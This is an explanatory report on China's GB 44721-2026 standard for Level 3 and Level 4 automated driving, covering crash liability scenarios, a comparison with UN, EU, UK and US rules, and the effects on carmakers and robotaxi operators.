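The case is more complicated if the system requested a takeover 12 seconds before the crash and the user was asleep. The system must keep driving during a request, so the user's sleep does not excuse the system's failure to brake, but a court might still find the user partly at fault. Guo proposes keeping "driver" as a legal category and dividing it in two. A human driver would have to stay fit to take over and do so when required, while a company acting as driver would have to keep the system working properly. The draft law adopts neither part of this proposal.

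Criminal liability is also uncertain. Pi Yong argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* that, unless the law adds special provisions, a person commits no traffic-crash offence by failing to take over from an automated system or by taking over too late to change the outcome. Pi proposes new criminal duties for manufacturers instead.

Responsibility is much clearer at Level 2. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published five guiding cases on road safety crimes, and Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after switching on assistance. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that this applies even to a driver who leaves the driver's seat.

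### If the driver took over just before the impact

Now suppose the system never recognises the van. The user looks up and grabs the wheel 40 m from the van, and the system exits. Stopping from 100 km/h at 7 m/s² takes 55 m, so even if the user brakes fully at once, the car hits the van at about 52 km/h. The user was in control at impact but could not have prevented the crash by braking.

Compensation depends on what caused the harm, and in this case the cause arose in the seconds before the takeover. But under the draft, the car became an ordinary vehicle when the system exited. Article 97 would not hold the manufacturer responsible for violations after that moment, nor would its burden of proof apply to them. Article 98 covers only crashes that happen while the system is active, but the police could still retrieve the data under their general powers in Article 87.

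The records are weakest in this case. The system never detected the van, so it never commanded hard braking, and it had exited before the collision. Under the 2022 draft, a triggered recorder would therefore save only the moment of the exit. A continuous recorder would have kept the data up to the exit. The ordinary event data recorder, which many cars also have, covers the last five seconds of speed, braking and steering but not what the cameras detected. The van driver would need the manufacturer's own logs, and the case could depend on whether the court can order the manufacturer to produce them.

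Precise timing also matters because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in a second. The drafters at one stage agreed to record time only to the second, which could make a takeover with 40 m left look like one with 68 m left, enough distance to stop if the driver braked fully at once.

The result changes if the user took over much earlier. Suppose the system issued a request and the user took the wheel 150 m from the van, but then looked down at a phone. The first UN driver model, which represents a person already watching the road, needs about 91 m to stop from this speed. The user had enough room to stop and would probably bear much of the loss. The system may still be partly at fault if its request came too late or it released control to someone who was not looking ahead.

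The law gives little guidance on situations between these two cases. A person who takes over at 95 m has slightly more room than the model driver needs, but may have been reading a second earlier. A court could compare that person with a driver who had been watching all along or with an ordinary L3 user who has just looked up, and the two comparisons could lead to opposite results.

| Fact to establish | Main evidence | Why it matters |
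|---|---|---|
| Whether the system was active | Recorded activation and exit | Decides who answers for violations under the draft law |
| When the system detected the van | Recorder or company logs | Helps to show a defect |
| When it requested a takeover | Recorded request | Shows how much time the user had |
| What the user did | Pedal and steering data from both recorders | Shows whether the user made the crash worse |
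| Whether the conditions suited the system | Location, speed and weather reports | Shows whether the system should have been active at all |

### Does the carmaker always pay from Level 3 upwards?

The draft law holds the carmaker responsible for traffic violations, but it has no equivalent rule for crash compensation. Article 91 keeps the existing order, in which compulsory insurance pays first and liability is then divided by fault, and Article 93 makes manufacturers liable for defects. The draft therefore doesn't support the popular claim that the carmaker always pays once a car reaches Level 3. That claim probably comes from reports such as RTHK's *Automated driving comes into view in law update* (2026), which says that the draft "lays blame for traffic violations on the carmaker".

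Another road user may be to blame. If a car cuts in so closely that no competent driver could have avoided a collision, its driver should pay. If a pedestrian causes a crash and the motor vehicle side is not at fault, the vehicle side still pays up to 10 per cent of the loss that insurance does not cover. This share does not depend on a defect in the vehicle, so the carmaker would not automatically bear it.

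When an automated car is at fault in a crash, the person or company that pays first may not be the one to blame. Duan and colleagues note that the guide for the national pilot makes the company using the car pay the vehicle's share, which it can then recover from a carmaker, software developer or safety officer at fault. Shenzhen's law, as first passed in 2022, made the driver pay whenever the car had one, but let the driver recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

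A Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since 30 June 2026 clarifies who is liable when someone has rented or borrowed a vehicle, according to Lexis China's *SPC Issues Interpretation on the Application of Law in Adjudicating Cases* (2026). An owner who lends an L3 car to a friend without explaining takeover requests might bear part of the loss from a crash.

The claim is closest to the truth when the system was active, the user followed the manufacturer's instructions and a defect caused the crash. The manufacturer should then ultimately bear most of the cost, even if an insurer or the owner pays first. Under the court's opinion, a buyer misled by advertising that presents a Level 2 car as self-driving can also claim against the manufacturer or seller, even though the buyer was legally the driver throughout.

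## How UN, EU, UK and US rules differ

On 24 June 2026, five weeks before China approved GB 44721-2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted two international rules on automated driving systems. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 have largely the same technical content, but they belong to different treaties and bind different countries. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to fit automated vehicles, including vehicles without driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

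### Two treaties

Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty among countries that mostly approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulations under this treaty bind the countries that apply them, and that those countries recognise one another's approvals. If Germany and Japan both apply Regulation No. 185, a carmaker with a German approval does not need a Japanese one.

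GTR 26 comes under a 1998 treaty whose members include China, the United States and Canada, but the regulation is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start its own procedure for adopting all or part of the text, and a member that finds it cannot do so must explain why to the forum in writing.

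A qualified majority can adopt a regulation under the 1958 treaty, while the 1998 treaty requires consensus, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). GTR 26 therefore had to suit both China, which approves vehicles before sale, and the United States, which does not. This is probably one reason it contains so few fixed limits.

Regulation No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Members have six months to object from the date of the treaty notice, 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which was too early for this regulation.

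China, the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the drafting of the UN regulation. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that China has been vice-chair of the responsible working party since 2018 and co-chaired its group on functional requirements. The UN and Chinese texts are therefore similar partly because the same people worked on both.

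### What the UN rules require

The January 2026 draft of the UN regulation required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The Chinese clause sets the same two requirements but says "attentive" instead of "careful". "Careful" is slightly stricter, because someone can watch the road attentively and still follow too closely. The difference matters less in practice because the June draft of the Chinese standard separately required the system to anticipate risks and keep a suitable distance.

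To meet the UN benchmark, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder, and the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after sale and report on their safety.

The working party approved a guidance document on these requirements in September 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the forum received a revised version in November and could adopt it at its next session, after another review in January 2027. A passage proposed for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and could use a driver model, rules of good behaviour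 or both. The passage does not treat any of these approaches as better than the others.

Seven parties, including China, asked in November for permission to begin a second phase of work. They plan at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. To stay aligned with the amended rules, China may have to revise its standard soon after it takes effect.

### Does the Chinese standard go further?

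MIIT says that GB 44721-2026 covers all the core technical requirements of GTR 26 and adds national ones. The two texts do match in their main parts, which cover the driving task, interaction with users, the safety management system, the safety case and three kinds of testing. Data recording is in a separate Chinese standard.

The match is weakest on reporting after sale. The Chinese management system covers safety after deployment, but the national standard for exchanging safety-event data is still being prepared. MIIT's claim of full coverage is more convincing for manufacturers' duties than for the authorities' means of checking them.

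The UN text has a few numeric limits. An amendment proposed in May 2026 and listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) set a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallback manoeuvres and required the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version of that proposal.

The June draft of the Chinese standard had more figures than GTR 26, but several match older UN and EU rules, including those for detection at 120 km/h, lane changes and standing passengers. China has gone beyond GTR 26 here mainly by collecting existing numbers in one mandatory text. This still helps manufacturers, because a number is easier to design to than a general description of good driving.

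*Level 3 and Level 4.* Like the Chinese standard, the UN rules separate systems that need a person as a fallback from those that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The Chinese standard adds detail, with separate annexes for L3 motorway systems and for L4. Its scope is narrower, since the UN rules extend to Level 5.

*User training.* Ma (2026) reports in *Automated driving global code greenlit* that the Chinese standard strengthens training and disclosure to prevent misuse and over-reliance. The June draft kept the system locked until the driver had completed training. If the final text kept that rule, the addition is substantial, because it goes beyond a duty to inform.

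In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed extending the UN rules on driver takeover. Under their proposals, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the car would stop any film it is showing as soon as the handover begins. The system would also reduce its control gradually and take control back if the driver is not handling the car safely, which would help when a driver grabs the wheel quickly but steers badly. Under the 2024 Chinese standard, the system may release control once the driver is holding the wheel and concentrating.

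*Test scenarios.* Annex 5 of the UN rules lists behaviour that a system may encounter from pedestrians, cyclists, animals and others. The advocacy organisation Sentient Futures proposed defining animals as road users too. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), some experts asked whether a system would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

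A laboratory cannot tell from a list of behaviours how fast the cyclist should travel or when the test counts as passed. The UK has also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment method, and that some assessment methods match no requirement. The uniform scenarios and inspection chapters in China's standard address this problem directly, so they are probably its most useful additions.

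### Is a UN approval valid in China?

A UN approval does not replace Chinese type approval. Countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 treaty, but China has joined only the 1998 one. A carmaker with a German certificate under Regulation No. 185 must still apply to MIIT, and a Chinese approval does not count in Germany.

A manufacturer may find it easier to reuse its evidence in China than its certificate. A safety case written for Regulation No. 185 would already contain a hazard analysis, simulation records and test results. The manufacturer would have to add the Chinese scenarios, detection distances and user training, and show that tests on German roads are relevant to traffic in Chongqing.

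### The European Union

The EU has used separate rules for Level 3 and for driverless vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. It is much more numerically detailed than GTR 26, with speeds, detection distances, warning times and a model driver for judging collisions. In September 2026 the UN working party approved amendments on safety management and on using the system in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The amendment on multiple territories matters in Europe because a car may enter a country with different traffic rules while its system is active.

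The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs vehicles that need no driver. It originally covered shuttles and taxis in a defined area, trips between fixed points, and automated parking in chosen car parks. Manufacturers could use it only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version, dated 24 March 2026, may set a different limit.

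The 2022 text also suggested a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, as an indication of what might be acceptable. Published accounts of the Chinese standard mention no such target. At an average of 40 km/h, the target equals one death per 400 million km, compared with roughly one per 148 million km for American drivers, by the rate that Kalra and Paddock used. It gives manufacturers a definite figure to aim for in their safety case, although no approval test could confirm that a system meets it.

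One member state's approval is valid throughout the EU, but each country controls traffic and local transport services. A driverless shuttle with an EU approval may therefore need further permission to carry passengers in a particular city.

Regulation No. 185 should eventually give manufacturers a more general approval route for both Level 3 and Level 4. The EU can make a UN regulation compulsory or accept it as an alternative to its own rules, and publication in the Official Journal completes the process. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate the regulation soon after its adoption.

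### The United Kingdom

The UK also applies the 1958 treaty, but its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation step. A vehicle first needs ordinary type approval. The government may then authorise it as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it.

Ministers must write a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. Under the Act, the principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without those vehicles.

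These aims can conflict. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million km a year and cause 100 injury crashes, while over the same distance careful drivers would cause 67 and robotaxis 60. The robotaxis replace 10 million km of human driving but also add 20 million km of trips by people who used to take the train. Human drivers then cause 90 crashes and the robotaxis 18, so the city has 108 crashes instead of 100, even though each robotaxi meets the driver benchmark. The Chinese benchmark would not show this increase because it compares the system only with a driver.

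The Act also covers more questions of responsibility than the Chinese standard can. Every authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when properly asked. Vehicles without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits an offence, which is a stronger deterrent than a recall.

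Most of the UK system is not yet in operation. In July 2026 the lawyer Ben Gardner wrote that the UK still had to prepare secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring (Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*). He expects the UN rules to shape the system's technical requirements.

### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA can test the vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and require recalls, but it does not approve models before sale. The standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection but not yet how well an automated system drives, so robotaxi companies do not have to certify driving performance.

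Waymo's cars have kept a steering wheel and pedals and can meet the ordinary US safety standards. A purpose-built car without those controls may fail several of the standards, including those on windscreen wipers and demisting, and then needs an exemption. A manufacturer can make no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles per year for general commercial use.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way to handle these exemptions. A company starts under conditions suited to what its system can do, and NHTSA can widen or change them later. The agency has also proposed amending the standards on gear displays, wipers, demisting, tyre labels and brakes, so that fewer driverless cars would need an exemption.

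A separate programme covers research and demonstrations. From 2016 to 2025 it exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and since April 2025 it has also accepted vehicles built in the United States.

Since 2021, an order from the US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. Between June 2025, when NHTSA narrowed the order, and the end of that year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 systems. These totals cannot show which kind of system is safer, because the fleets drive different distances on different roads. The reports are more useful as leads for investigators. By July 2026, NHTSA's inquiries to companies under the revised order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

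In the US, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and states regulate its use. California requires permits for testing and for driverless service, and another to carry paying passengers. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, about three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash. Cruise's federal recall followed in November. A state permit can work much like an approval, but only in that state.

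*New federal standards.* NHTSA began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving systems. American law requires such standards to be objective, and manufacturers must be able to tell whether a vehicle passes. The United States voted for GTR 26 but may find it difficult to adopt as a binding federal standard, because "at least as safe as a competent and careful driver" would hardly meet that requirement. NHTSA would have to turn the phrase into measurable tests, such as a cut-in at a given speed and distance. The agency is also collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks.

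*Bills in Congress.* The main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety requirements, override some state laws and allow cars without manual controls. Carmakers and Waymo's industry association support it and unions oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee passed it 12–11 in February 2026, according to Congress Docket. A separate draft would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

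Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle if its manufacturer has developed a safety case that meets the Act's requirements. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit safety cases routinely to the regulator. Without that requirement, states could be unable to ban a vehicle even if no official had read its safety case.

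The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that by June a House transport bill included provisions for automated commercial vehicles, while the committee responsible for vehicle design had left major automated-driving provisions out of its own modernisation bill. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain.

### The systems compared

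The Chinese column combines the final standard with figures from its drafts, and the UN column refers to Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26.

| | China | UN | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Competent and attentive driver | Competent and careful driver | Careful driver for L3; no unreasonable risk for driverless vehicles | Careful and competent drivers, plus safer roads overall | No federal benchmark for automated driving |
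| Approval before sale | Yes | Yes under No. 185; GTR 26 leaves it to each country | Yes | Yes, plus authorisation as self-driving | No, except exemptions; some states require permits for use |
| Safety case | Required and inspected | Required and assessed | Safety documentation and audit | Details depend on secondary legislation | Not required federally; proposed in a bill |
| Numeric limits | Several, mainly for L3 | Few | Many for L3, fewer for driverless vehicles | From UN rules and later national rules | None for automated driving |
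| Crash reporting | Manufacturer's duty; national data standard in preparation | Manufacturer reports to the authority | Manufacturer reports to the authority | Duties under the Act, details to follow | Federal order since 2021 |
| Liability for injuries | Fault and product liability | Left to national law | National traffic law and EU product liability rules | Insurer pays first and can recover from the manufacturer | Mainly state law |

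### Should an authority approve the car first?

The advantage of approval before sale is that somebody outside the company examines the system before it can hurt anyone. This matters more as fleets grow. If a software flaw caused one serious crash per five million km, a fleet of 500 robotaxis, each driving 200 km a day, would have one such crash every 50 days. The operator could find the flaw after the first or second. But 200,000 private L3 cars, each driving 25 km a day under the system, would have one such crash every day from the start. If the manufacturer took two weeks to recognise the pattern and disable the system, there would be 14 serious crashes in that time.

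Pedestrians have no say in whether a neighbour buys an automated car, and few buyers can judge its software. An approval authority can demand the safety case, question the engineers and refuse to approve the model. Lawsuits and recalls are possible only once someone has identified a defect, and often only after an injury.

Supporters of self-certification can answer that nobody learns how safe a system is without letting it drive. Waymo drove 91 million driverless kilometres up to January 2025 in the US, which has no federal approval of driving systems, and this produced better evidence than any approval test could. Delaying a safer system also leads to more injuries. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes per 100 million km and a new system would cause 20. If its fleet would drive 100 million km a year, an 18-month approval delay would result in 120 more injury crashes.

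This estimate assumes that the delayed system is a good one. American rules allowed both Waymo and Cruise to expand, and in 2023 both ran driverless cars in San Francisco. An authority cannot know in advance whether an applicant is more like Waymo or Cruise, though questioning its engineers can help.

Self-certification also leaves responsibility clearly with the manufacturer. Under US law, a company that meets a federal vehicle standard can still be liable under common law. In China, by contrast, a manufacturer might argue that a car that meets GB 44721-2026 has no legal defect. An approval certificate can make a company less careful if its managers think approval fulfills their duty.

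Approval can also be superficial. Under the 1958 treaty, manufacturers can choose which country's authority to apply to, and the other countries rely on its work. In reply to a question from Switzerland, the UK's representative said that the rules on authorities' expertise applied only to countries that grant approvals, not to those that receive them, according to UNECE. A weak authority could therefore let a poor system into many markets. Volkswagen diesel cars rigged to cheat emissions tests had passed approval before sale in Europe and in the United States, where emissions are an exception to self-certification.

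Self-certification works best when outsiders can repeat the test. NHTSA can buy a car, measure its braking distance and compare the result with the standard. It cannot check a claim that the car drives like a careful person in the same way, because that depends on thousands of situations and on evidence the company holds. A manufacturer trying to meet a launch date is poorly placed to judge its own evidence, so for Level 3 cars sold in large numbers to the public, the case for approval is stronger than the case for self-certification.

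The case is less clear for a small robotaxi fleet whose operator can stop every car within minutes. Letting a company start with a few vehicles and add more if their record is good can protect the public while producing evidence that a test track cannot. NHTSA's adjustable exemptions follow this pattern, as do the Chinese city rules that require companies to drive with a safety officer in the car before they operate without one. The regulator needs reliable crash reports to judge the record, and it must be willing to stop the expansion if the record is bad.

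## What the standard changes for carmakers and robotaxi operators

GB 44721-2026 applies only to companies that want to sell Level 3 or Level 4 cars. For most carmakers, the Level 2 standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is more urgent, because most new cars already have Level 2 systems. More than 30 per cent offer navigation-assisted driving, in which the car follows a planned route while the driver supervises, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

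Under a broader related rule, the factory certificate for an intelligent connected vehicle must state its level of automation from 1 July 2027, Liu Junling (2026) reports in the Securities Times article *高阶智驾落地提速 多家公司透露布局进展*. Buyers will then be able to check claims that a car is "practically Level 3".

### The work before a first application

A carmaker that wants to apply for L3 approval soon after 1 July 2027 has to finalize the hardware first. The table separates work the carmaker can still do on a finished design from work that changes the car. The rows on detection and training are based on the June 2026 draft.

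| Work | Can the carmaker add it to an existing design? |
|---|---|
| Backup steering, braking, power and computing | Only by changing the hardware |
| Detection at the required distances | By software, if the sensors already reach far enough |
| Driver monitoring | By software, if the cabin has suitable sensors |
| Lock until the driver has completed training | By software |
| Safety management system | Yes, but staff need time to build up records for inspectors |
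| Safety case and tests | Yes, if the company kept the evidence behind its design decisions |

A company whose current cars have a backup steering controller is well ahead of one that has to redesign the steering, even if the second company has better driving software.

A carmaker must complete its tests and safety case before the laboratory can test the final version of its software. If it plans to apply in July 2027 but changes its braking software in May, it must first repeat every test that depends on braking and revise the safety case. Companies will probably freeze their software well before they apply, so the first buyers may get a version that is already several months old.

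### Costs and smaller carmakers

Forecasts of higher costs are common, but few include a figure. Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving, Effective 2027* (2026) predicts that large carmakers can afford the expense but smaller ones may go out of business. Valeo's Gu Jianmin told Xiao and Ge that the standard would support "survival of the fittest". Valeo sells sensors to carmakers, so it stands to gain if they need more equipment.

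The argument that larger companies have an advantage rests on fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety case and tests for one model cost 200 million yuan. A company that sells 500,000 cars spends 400 yuan per car on them, while one that sells 20,000 spends 10,000 yuan. The cost per car of a second brake controller differs much less between the two companies.

A small carmaker can buy its driving system from a supplier that spreads the development cost over several customers. The carmaker saves less on approval, because the safety case has to cover its own vehicle, including the brakes and sensor positions. Buying from suppliers could also leave many brands dependent on a few systems, so that a software fault in one would affect every brand using it.

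The rule may benefit some companies that already test thoroughly. They compete with rivals that save money by testing less, and a common minimum reduces that disadvantage. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told Xiao and Ge that the rule would help curb the practice of treating consumers as test subjects.

### What carmakers have said and done

BYD announced on 2 December 2026 that it had a permit to test Level 3 in Denza N9 SUVs at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). BYD received its first permit to test Level 3 on motorways and expressways in July 2023. In October 2026 its senior vice-president, Yang Dongsheng, said that commercial Level 3 could arrive in 2028, with more advanced automation perhaps one or two years later.

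If Yang is right, BYD's first sale will come at least four and a half years after its first test permit. Internet Info Agency wrote in June that BYD could launch compliant cars quickly. Yang's date is the better evidence, since a carmaker's executive has good reason to promise an early launch.

The same June article reports, without giving sources, that XPeng has made progress on compliance, that Chery has begun working with Huawei's subsidiary Yinwang, and that Huawei's ADS driving system already meets the technical requirements. The claim about ADS was premature, because the authorities had not yet approved the final text. The standard also applies to complete vehicles, so a supplier's system cannot comply on its own.

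At the Guangzhou motor show in November 2026, several brands used Level 3 as a selling point. Liu Junling names Li Auto and two brands that work with Huawei, Aito and Qijing. They advertised either backup equipment designed for Level 3 or permits to test Level 3 cars on the road. Neither the equipment nor a test permit allows a buyer to stop watching the road. If MIIT never approved the function, the buyer would have paid for equipment that at best makes the Level 2 system more reliable.

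Suppliers also blur the line between Level 2 and Level 3. WeRide, which develops robotaxis and sells driving software to carmakers, describes one product as "L2++/L3". It had delivered more than 100,000 sets by the end of September 2026, according to its stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The models WeRide names come from the GAC group. At that time MIIT had approved Level 3 driving only in the Changan and BAIC cars, so owners of the GAC models still had to supervise the driving.

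### Foreign carmakers and Chinese exporters

The standard makes no exception for imported cars or foreign brands. BMW and Mercedes-Benz obtained permits to test Level 3 cars in China in December 2023, but neither was among the first two companies to win product approval.

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" requires a supervising driver, so the version sold to private owners falls under China's Level 2 standard. To offer Level 3 in China, Tesla would need approval for a camera-only car, which the June draft permitted in principle. *China enhances role in autonomous driving standards* (Cheng, 2026) reports that at a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2026, executives from Tesla and Waymo urged lawmakers to ease regulatory constraints.

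Foreign companies also start with less experience of Chinese traffic. A domestic carmaker may have recorded millions of encounters with electric bicycles, while a company that developed its system abroad has to collect or buy such recordings. Foreign carmakers would face this difficulty regardless of what the standard requires.

Sidley expects that similar rules at home and abroad may make Chinese automated vehicles easier to export, which could push the United States and others to adopt national standards. Exporters would benefit mainly by reusing evidence in foreign applications, because other countries do not recognise a Chinese approval. Similar rules would not open the American market, because a January 2025 US rule bars cars with Chinese automated driving software from model year 2027.

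Chinese robotaxi companies have expanded abroad without waiting for the standard. WeRide earned 45.7 per cent of its revenue outside China in the third quarter of 2026 and has about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East. In September it obtained a national licence to test in Spain, together with Uber and another partner. That month its competitor Pony AI began carrying invited passengers in Zagreb in cars with nobody at the wheel. Foreign authorities granted these permissions case by case, so they did not require a Chinese certificate.

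### Industry's part in the drafting

SESEC and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* name the subcommittee that developed GB 44721-2026 but no companies. The same subcommittee's work on the data recorder standard shows how industry can take part. According to the drafting note by 汽标委智能网联汽车分标委, it formed the project group from organisations that had applied to join. The carmaker Geely and the robotaxi operator Baidu were among the lead organisations, alongside the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, a research centre of the police ministry, and the market regulator's centre for defective products.

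Companies in that position could favour themselves by asking for equipment that only they have, which would keep rivals out, or by keeping the requirements low enough for their existing cars to pass. The second is harder to notice. If all of these companies had sensors that reached 150 m, none would object to a minimum of 130 m or have much reason to propose 200 m. A minimum set too low would put road users at greater risk.

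The case for involving companies is that they know what a car can measure. Officials working alone might, for example, have required the recorder to store weather data that turned out to be worthless. GB 44721-2026 takes technical feasibility and "industrial adaptability" into account, according to an official explanation reposted in translation by Webull. That is reasonable for a rule companies have to follow, but it also means the industry's present abilities influenced the standard.

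The standard's published content gives little support to the charge that established firms wrote it to exclude others. It does not require a particular type of sensor, and companies outside the project group could comment on two drafts. Evidence that a requirement was set too low would have to come from those comments and the drafters' reasons for rejecting them.

### How large the robotaxi fleets are

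Pony AI's figures come from its filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's come from its filing and from 新快报's *文远知行Q3季度营收3.2亿元创新高，海外占比近半* (2026).

| | Pony AI | WeRide |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 2,768 on 30 September 2026 | Over 2,300 on 31 October 2026 |
| Growth | Target of 3,500 by the end of the year | Up 26 per cent in a quarter |
| Cities | Target of 20 worldwide by the end of the year | Over 60, in 13 countries |
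| Revenue, third quarter | US$44.6 million | US$48.0 million |
| Robotaxi revenue | About 40 per cent of the total | Over 100 million yuan, more than 90 per cent of it from abroad |

Baidu's Apollo Go operated in 30 cities in October 2026, according to 潮涌AI's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an analysis of Pony AI's results. City counts are a poor measure of size because a company can enter a city with a handful of cars, and WeRide's total of 60 includes places where it runs only buses or street sweepers.

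These fleets are small compared with the forecasts. Sidley mentions an estimate of 500,000 robotaxis on Chinese roads by 2030. Pony AI and WeRide together have about 5,000, some of them abroad. Even if China already had 15,000 robotaxis, its fleet would have to more than double every year to reach that estimate.

Pony AI's insurance costs give some outside evidence about safety. The premium for each of its newest cars fell by 19 per cent on renewal, to about 40 per cent of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. This suggests that insurers expect fewer or cheaper claims, but large customers can also negotiate discounts, and the filing does not separate the two effects.

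Neither company has yet turned its growth into a secure business. Pony AI made an operating loss of US$68.7 million in the quarter. It reports that individual cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn more than they cost to run, but 潮涌AI points out that this leaves out the costs of research at headquarters and of starting in new cities. National vehicle approval could make it cheaper to start in new cities.

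### One vehicle approval, many operating permits

Pony AI's newest robotaxis come in three models, developed with BAIC, GAC and Toyota. If ten cities each assess all three, the company goes through 30 vehicle assessments. Under a national system, it would need product approval for each of the three models, and then permission to run a service in each of the ten cities. Expanding to another city would not require assessing the same models again.

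The carmaker would have to apply for those approvals, because the standard places its duties on vehicle manufacturers. The carmaker and the robotaxi company need contracts that let them share technical knowledge, such as why the robotaxi company's software brakes for a plastic bag or how the carmaker's brakes behave when they overheat. The contracts also need to settle who can stop the fleet after a crash.

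Article 96 of the draft traffic law would make national approval more valuable by letting a registered vehicle use automated driving within its design operating conditions. Approval and registration could then be enough for the private owner of an L3 car, but a robotaxi company would still need the permissions in the lower rows of the table.

| Permission | Who decides | Likely effect of national product approval |
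|---|---|---|
| To make and sell the model | MIIT | The manufacturer obtains it once for the whole country |
| Number plates | City police | Cities have less reason to test the vehicle again |
| To carry paying passengers or goods | Transport authorities | None |
| Remote staff and rescue crews | National guidelines and city rules | None |
| Streets and hours of service | City authorities | Uncertain until the traffic law passes |

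In Shanghai's consultation draft, the city's economic commission approves products under national rules, the police issue plates, and the transport commission oversees commercial services. The transport ministry's 2022 draft guide required operators of automated taxis, coaches and lorries to hold the ordinary licence for their trade. It also banned automated vehicles from carrying dangerous goods, so meeting GB 44721-2026 would not have allowed a lorry to deliver petrol.

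Local permission can matter more to a robotaxi business than the car. Pony AI used a demonstration licence it obtained in April 2026 to join its two service areas in Guangzhou into one of over 1,000 square kilometres. It is also the only company running a commercial driverless service at Shenzhen's airport. A competitor with an identical, nationally approved car would still need permission to pick up passengers there. Cities have good reasons to limit the number of cars outside a terminal, but they could also use these limits to favour a local company.

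### Robotaxis already in service

Under the transition dates reported from the June draft, no one has to rebuild cars already on the road, so a robotaxi running under a city permit in June 2027 can probably keep running on 1 July. The city can set stricter terms when it renews the permit, which could include compliance with the standard.

The extra year for existing models may not help robotaxi companies much, because it covers only models that already have approval. A robotaxi that has run only on test and demonstration permits has no product approval as a Level 4 vehicle. An application after 1 July 2027 would probably count as new, so the model would have to comply at once. The Changan and BAIC cars already have approval and could use the full transition.

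A robotaxi fleet could contain two generations of cars under different rules. Suppose an operator has 1,000 older cars on demonstration permits and adds 1,000 approved ones. An update that improves braking for cyclists would need national approval for the new cars, while the older ones would follow the city's procedure. If one authority took a month longer, half the fleet would get the improvement a month later than the rest. Operators will have a strong incentive to retire the older cars early.

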